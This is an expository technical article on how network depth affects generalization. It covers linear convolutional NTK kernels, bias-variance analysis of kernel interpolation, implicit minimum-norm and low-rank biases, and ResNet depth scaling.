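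Theorists disagree about how strongly to scale each block. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, argues that with $1/\sqrt L$ the random initial weights dominate each block, so it responds almost linearly to changes in its weights and cannot learn features of its own. Scaling by roughly $1/L$ avoids this. Yang and colleagues object that $1/L$ makes neighbouring layers nearly identical, which wastes weights, and that it gave a higher training loss in their experiments. Part of the disagreement is about architecture, since Yang and colleagues' recipe is optimal for one-layer blocks but, they found, works less well for two-layer blocks like those in Nichani and colleagues' ResNets.

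Under the $1/L$ scaling, Chizat proved that after a fixed number of training steps, a network with $M$ hidden units per block differs from its infinite limit by at most an amount of order

$$\frac1L+\frac1{\sqrt{LM}}$$

Depth therefore largely substitutes for width, and the network approaches the same limit even with one hidden unit per block. In the same regime, *Outputs Converge Faster than Hidden States in Trained Deep ResNets* (November 2026) proves a new upper bound on how fast trained networks converge as depth and width grow.

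If depth only brings a network closer to a fixed limit, test risk should level off at large depth. But it can still be lowest at a smaller depth, and the convergence results don't establish how well the limiting network does on new images. Chizat's bound also assumes a fixed number of training steps, while Nichani and colleagues trained their ResNets long enough to interpolate the training data.

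## Why does a linear convolutional kernel have a best depth?

Nichani and colleagues removed the ReLUs to calculate the depth at which test risk is lowest. Without ReLUs, the network is linear at any depth, so they could work out exactly how each added layer changes the kernel.

### One matrix for each depth

For two images $x$ and $x'$ of $p$ pixels each, the linear CNTK has the form

$$K_D(x,x') = x^\top \Theta_D\, x' = \sum_{i,j}\Theta_D[i,j]\;x_i\,x'_j$$

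Entry $(i,j)$ of the $p\times p$ matrix $\Theta_D$ is the weight the kernel gives to the product of pixel $i$ in one image and pixel $j$ in the other. The network has $D$ convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer, so its depth is $D+1$.

The starting matrix $\Theta_0$ depends on whether the network ends with flattening or average pooling. With flattening, $\Theta_0$ is the identity matrix, so the kernel compares the images pixel by pixel. With average pooling, every entry of $\Theta_0$ is 1, so the kernel is the product of the two images' total brightnesses.

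Each convolutional layer then changes the matrix by a fixed rule. For a row of pixels and filters of size 3, the rule is

$$\Theta_D[i,j] \;\propto\; \Theta_{D-1}[i-1,j-1] + \Theta_{D-1}[i,j] + \Theta_{D-1}[i+1,j+1]$$

Each entry becomes the sum of itself and its two neighbours along the diagonal because the filter weights are shared across positions. The weights are independent random numbers, and products of different weights average to zero, leaving only products in which the same weight acts on both images. A weight that multiplies the pixel to the left of $i$ in the first image also multiplies the pixel to the left of $j$ in the second, so the two positions shift together. The rule omits a constant factor that depends on depth, but rescaling the kernel doesn't change its predictions.

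### Four pixels with zero padding

With zero padding, entries outside the matrix count as zero. The table shows the rule applied to a row of four pixels with average pooling. It lists the matrix by diagonal because each diagonal evolves separately.

| Convolutional layers | Same pixel | Pixels 1 apart | Pixels 2 apart | Pixels 3 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
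| 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 2 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5, 8, 8, 5 | 5, 7, 5 | 4, 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 13, 21, 21, 13 | 12, 17, 12 | 8, 8 | 1 |
| Long-run growth per layer | 2.618 | 2.414 | 2 | 1 |

The growth rates come from a formula for matrices of this type. For pixels $m$ apart in a row of $p$, the rate is

$$1 + 2\cos\left(\frac{\pi}{p-m+1}\right)$$

Each entry is also a count of paths. Two markers start at positions $i$ and $j$, and at each layer they move together one step left, one step right or not at all. The entry is the number of ways they can do this without either leaving the row. Markers that are far apart have less room to move, so fewer of their paths stay within the row.

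The weight on pairs of different pixels therefore shrinks relative to the main diagonal. In the four-pixel example, the entry for the two middle pixels after ten layers is 8,119, compared with 17,711 for a middle pixel paired with itself. After 50 layers, the first entry is less than 2% of the second. In the limit of infinite depth, pairs of different pixels get no weight, and the diagonal entry for pixel $i$ is proportional to $\sin\frac{\pi i}{p+1}$. With four pixels, a middle pixel then counts about 1.6 times as much as an outer one.

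Images work the same way, except that each entry becomes a sum of nine terms and the growth rates for the two directions multiply. In a row of 28 pixels, the width of an MNIST digit, the weight on pixels 20 apart eventually halves about every 19 layers relative to the diagonal. Halving takes about 64 layers for pixels 14 apart and about 2,400 for immediate neighbours. So depth gradually shrinks the distance over which the kernel combines pixels.

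For pooled kernels on 28×28 images, Nichani and colleagues plotted the leading eigenvector of $\Theta_D$, the pattern of pixels the kernel responds to most strongly. At small depths it averages over many pixels, and at large depths it is a single pixel. At intermediate depths it groups pixels over some fixed distance, so if the labels depend on groups of a certain size, an intermediate depth should work best.

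The argument holds only with average pooling. With flattening, all entries off the main diagonal start at zero and stay zero, so the kernel never groups pixels, and depth only shifts weight towards the centre of the image.

It also needs zero padding. With circular padding, markers never leave the row, so every entry triples at every layer and the predictions are the same at all depths. In this model, depth matters only because of what happens at the image border. But the CNTK with ReLUs had U-shaped test loss under both kinds of padding, so the linear mechanism can't fully explain that result.

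### Bias and variance for any linear kernel

To connect the matrix to test risk, Nichani and colleagues used linear regression with more pixels than examples, $n<p$. The inputs are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, and the labels are $y = x^\top\beta + \varepsilon$, where $\beta$ is the true set of weights and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $X$ be the table of training inputs, with one row per example, and $Y$ the list of their labels. For any matrix $\Theta$, the kernel's prediction is

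$$\hat f(x) = x^\top\Theta X^\top (X\Theta X^\top)^{-1} Y$$

This predictor fits the training labels exactly. Nichani and colleagues proved that its expected squared error on a new input, leaving out the noise in that input's own label, splits into a squared bias and a variance:

$$\mathcal B = \mathbb E_X\big\|\big(I-\Theta X^\top(X\Theta X^\top)^{-1}X\big)\beta\big\|_\Sigma^2, \qquad \mathcal V = \sigma^2\,\mathbb E_X\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[(X\Theta X^\top)^{-2}X\Theta\Sigma\Theta X^\top\big]$$

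where $\|z\|_\Sigma^2 = z^\top\Sigma z$ is the average squared output that weights $z$ produce on new inputs. The bias is the part of $\beta$ that the kernel misses even with clean labels. The variance comes entirely from fitting the noise.

The variance is at its lowest when $\Theta$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$, and its value there is

$$\mathcal V = \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1}$$

The predictor has to fit the noise in the training labels exactly. The variance is the average squared output, on new inputs, of the part of the predictor that fits this noise. Among all weights that fit the noise, a kernel with $\Theta=\Sigma^{-1}$ gives the ones with the smallest average squared output. With 20 pixels, 10 examples and a noise variance of 0.01, no kernel can get the variance below about 0.011.

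The bias is lowest when $\Theta = \beta\beta^\top$, which responds only to the true weights $\beta$. Nichani and colleagues proved that mixing any share of $\beta\beta^\top$ into $\Theta$ never increases the bias. For a given training set, adding $\beta\beta^\top$ to $\Theta$ divides the squared bias by $(1+z)^2$, where $z = \beta^\top X^\top(X\Theta X^\top)^{-1}X\beta$ is never negative.

The proposition only compares a kernel with the same kernel after some of the answer is mixed in, so it doesn't rank two arbitrary kernels. Adding a convolutional layer changes $\Theta$ in a different way, so the proposition doesn't imply that bias first falls and then rises with depth.

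*When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) had already studied the same predictor in a different setting. Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies each gradient by a fixed matrix before taking a step, and in linear regression that matrix plays the role of $\Theta$. The paper derives exact formulas for the bias and the variance in the limit where $p$ and $n$ grow in a fixed ratio $\gamma = p/n > 1$. The variance is again lowest when $\Theta = \Sigma^{-1}$, where it equals $\sigma^2/(\gamma-1)$. Nichani and colleagues mention closed formulas in such a limit as future work, but this paper already provides them under some assumptions.

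To find the matrix with the lowest bias, Amari and colleagues treat the true weights as random and assume that $\Theta$ and $\Sigma$ have the same eigenvectors. This matrix weights each eigenvector by the average squared size of the true weights along it. It generally differs from $\Sigma^{-1}$, which has the lowest variance, and a matrix between the two can have lower total error than either. So the depth with the lowest bias will usually differ from the depth with the lowest variance, and noisier labels should move the best depth towards the one with the lowest variance.

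### The best depth depends on the target

To measure how well a kernel matches the true weights, Nichani and colleagues use

$$g(D) = 1 - \frac{(u^\top\Theta_D u)^2}{\|\Theta_D\|_F^2}, \qquad u = \frac{\beta}{\|\beta\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The measure is 0 when $\Theta_D$ is a multiple of $\beta\beta^\top$ and 1 when the kernel doesn't respond to $\beta$ at all, so lower is better. The table gives its value for the four-pixel kernel with pooling and three possible targets.

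| Convolutional layers | Sum of all four pixels | Sum of the middle two | One middle pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Limit | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For the sum of the middle two pixels, the match is best at seven layers and gets worse with more or fewer. For the sum of all four pixels, each added layer makes the match worse, while for a single pixel every listed increase in depth improves it. A middle depth is therefore best only for targets of middle scale, and no general theorem shows that test risk is U-shaped in depth, even for linear kernels.

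Nichani and colleagues' two illustrations of their theory don't fill this gap, because both are constructed to have a minimum at a chosen depth. In the first, the kernels come from linear CNTKs on rows of 20 pixels, and the data covariance is proportional to $\Theta_{50}^{-1}$, so by the theorem the variance is lowest at 50 layers. In the second, the covariance is the identity and the kernel at "depth" $D$ is $\beta\beta^\top + |D-10|\,I$. This family doesn't come from any network, and the bias is lowest at $D=10$ because the kernel there is $\beta\beta^\top$, which is built from the target $\beta$ alone.

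### Zeros and ones from MNIST

A test on handwritten digits is better evidence, because the researchers didn't choose the best depth in advance. They took 50 zeros and 50 ones from MNIST, labelled them 1 and −1, and solved for weights $\beta$ that fit all 100 images exactly. These 100 images served as the whole data distribution. In each trial they drew 10 of them, fitted the linear CNTK at a range of depths and measured the loss on all 100. They averaged the losses over 20 trials.

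Test loss fell with depth and then rose. It was lowest at about the depth where $g(D)$ was lowest, consistent with the alignment argument. The labels have no noise, so the test loss comes only from bias.

The test uses only 10 training images and one pair of digits that are easy to tell apart. The agreement between the two curves is also slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because $g(D)$ depends on which weights the researchers used as $\beta$, while the test loss depends only on the labels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so infinitely many sets of weights fit 100 images exactly, and any of them could have been used as $\beta$.

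Nichani and colleagues leave the extension to kernels with ReLUs as future work. Nichani's MIT thesis, *An Empirical and Theoretical Analysis of the Role of Depth* (2021), from the same month as the revised paper, presents the same analysis of infinitely wide linear networks.

### The earlier explanation: solutions of minimum norm

Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler explained the rise in test risk differently in the first version of the paper, *Do Deeper Convolutional Networks Perform Better?* (2020). They trained linear convolutional networks of ordinary width and examined the single linear map that each one computes. As they added layers, the Frobenius norm of this map fell towards the smallest norm of any linear map that fits the training data. A one-layer fully connected network trained from zero learns the map with this smallest norm. They proposed that deep convolutional networks do badly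 because they come to resemble fully connected ones.

Their main example is a toy task with 6×6 colour images. The training set has two images, one with a blue pixel in the upper left corner (class 1) and one with a red pixel there (class −1). Each of the 200 test images has one blue or red pixel in the lower right 3×3 quadrant. Linear convolutional networks with 5 layers of 32 filters classified every test image correctly for all five random seeds. Networks with 20 or more layers classified both training images correctly, but their test accuracy was about 50%, which is chance level.

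The minimum-norm solution also gets 50% because its output on every test image is 0. It has a weight of 1 on blue and −1 on red in the upper left corner, and zero weight everywhere else. A solution that works has the same two weights at all 36 positions. This raises the norm from $\sqrt2\approx1.4$ to $\sqrt{72}\approx8.5$, so a method biased toward small norms will avoid it.

The linear kernel of the 2021 version behaves similarly on this task. With pooling and zero padding, its output on the blue training image is always 1. Its output on a test image with a blue pixel, averaged over the nine possible positions, is about 0.13 after 5 layers and 0.0007 after 20. These outputs keep the right sign, so the kernel would classify every test image correctly, unlike the trained networks, but its squared loss would approach that of a predictor that always outputs 0 as depth increases.

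The two explanations differ, though, on what happens at infinite depth. With zero padding, the infinitely deep linear kernel weights pixels near the centre more heavily, so it doesn't give the plain minimum-norm solution. With circular padding and flattening, the linear kernel gives that solution at every depth.

In 2020, Nichani and colleagues also trained linear autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. They measured the stable rank of the learned map, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. It roughly counts how many directions the map uses. Both the norm and the stable rank of the map fell as they added convolutional layers, with either one or five training images. With one image, a single convolutional layer must learn a map of full rank, because its shared weights can't single out that image. Deeper networks came close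 to a projection onto the training image.

They said they hadn't shown the same for networks with ReLUs, and left open whether the norm of the functions learned by deep nonlinear convolutional networks approaches that of fully connected ones.

### Depth doesn't always lead to the minimum norm

An earlier theorem points the other way. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, studied linear networks with filters as wide as the whole input, circular padding and a classification loss. A fully connected linear network with one output ends up at the solution of smallest ordinary norm at any depth. For a convolutional network with $L$ layers, including the final fully connected one, gradient descent instead tends towards solutions with a small value of

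$$\|\hat\beta\|_{2/L} = \Big(\sum_k|\hat\beta_k|^{2/L}\Big)^{L/2}$$

where $\hat\beta_k$ is the strength of the $k$-th wave when one writes the learned weights as a sum of waves. As $L$ grows, this measure increasingly favours weights made of only a few waves.

A linear network can fit a single training pixel in a row of 16 by putting a weight of 1 on that pixel alone or on all 16 positions. The Euclidean norm is 1 for the single-pixel weights and 4 for the even weights, so a fully connected network learns the single-pixel weights. The corresponding penalty for a two-layer convolutional network is 4 for both. With four layers, it is 64 for the single-pixel weights and still 4 for the even weights. So in this setting, depth moves a convolutional network away from the minimum-norm solution and towards weights that would work at every position.

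The theorem and the toy task differ in filter size, padding, loss and number of channels, so they don't directly contradict each other. Filter size alone can change the outcome. *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm* (Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar, 2021) shows that in a two-layer network with filters of size 1, keeping the weights small amounts to keeping the ordinary norm of the learned function small. With filters as wide as the input, it amounts to keeping the sum of the wave strengths small. For single-channel inputs, the number of output channels makes no difference. The paper's exact formulas don't cover networks with many layers of 3×3 filters.

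### When a pull towards low rank hurts and when it helps

The falling stable rank in the 2020 experiments fits a wider pattern. Deeper networks tend to learn functions that pass information through fewer dimensions. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains why this happens in linear networks that classify inputs into $K$ classes. If the weight matrices in a product all have the same norm, and each splits it equally among $r$ directions, then each direction gets a larger share when $r$ is small, and this advantage multiplies from layer to layer.

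In the solution that ordinary classifiers often reach, the classes spread out as far as possible in angle, which takes $K-1$ directions. With $L$ layers above the first, the outputs of a solution of rank $r$ are larger by a factor of

$$\Big(\frac{K-1}{r}\Big)^{L/2}$$

for the same size of weights. With 10 classes, rank 2 and $L=4$, the factor is about 20. Larger outputs make the network more confident and lower its training loss, but the classes lie closer together in angle. Garrod and colleagues suggest that such solutions may overfit more and generalize worse. They also found that extra width pushes training towards higher rank, which would help to explain why width and depth affect test risk differently.

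For fully connected ReLU networks, Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, reached a conclusion similar to the U-shape. The bottleneck rank of a function is the smallest number $k$ for which one can compress the input to $k$ numbers and still compute the function from them. A layer that only passes on $k$ numbers adds $k$ to the network's sum of squared weights. Keeping the weights small therefore favors compressing the signal to fewer numbers, and more strongly as the number of such layers grows.

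If the true function has rank above 1, too much depth is harmful in theory, because the network with the lowest penalised loss fits the data with a function of approximately rank 1. Such a function can fit the data because a curve parameterised by a single number can pass through any finite set of outputs, however poorly it fits the true function between them. With more training examples, the curve has to become longer and steeper, which increases the penalty. Jacot therefore argues that the network recovers the true rank at a range of middle depths, and that this range grows with the number of examples.

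In Jacot's experiments, however, gradient descent never settled on too low a rank, even in very deep networks. Jacot thinks it probably stops at one of many local minima instead. The theory also assumes fully connected layers, whereas a residual block can copy its input with all its weights at zero. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) still finds a weaker bias towards low rank in linear ResNets, which favour something between a small rank and a small sum of singular values.

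The pull towards low rank helps when the target has low rank. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorization, in which a product of weight matrices has to reconstruct an unknown matrix from a few measurements. It considers a method that draws random weights until some fit the data, instead of using gradient descent. For a rank-1 target and linear layers, the paper proves that the chance of a fit that generalizes badly shrinks at least as fast as one over the depth, because a product of many random matrices is close to rank 1.

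In the experiments on 5×5 matrices with 15 measurements, these random fits improved as depth grew to ten layers, while gradient descent did well at every depth. Extra width made the random fits worse, until they were no better than chance. The proof applies only to rank-1 targets, so it doesn't cover cases like Jacot's, where the true rank is higher and a strong bias towards rank 1 leads to the wrong function.
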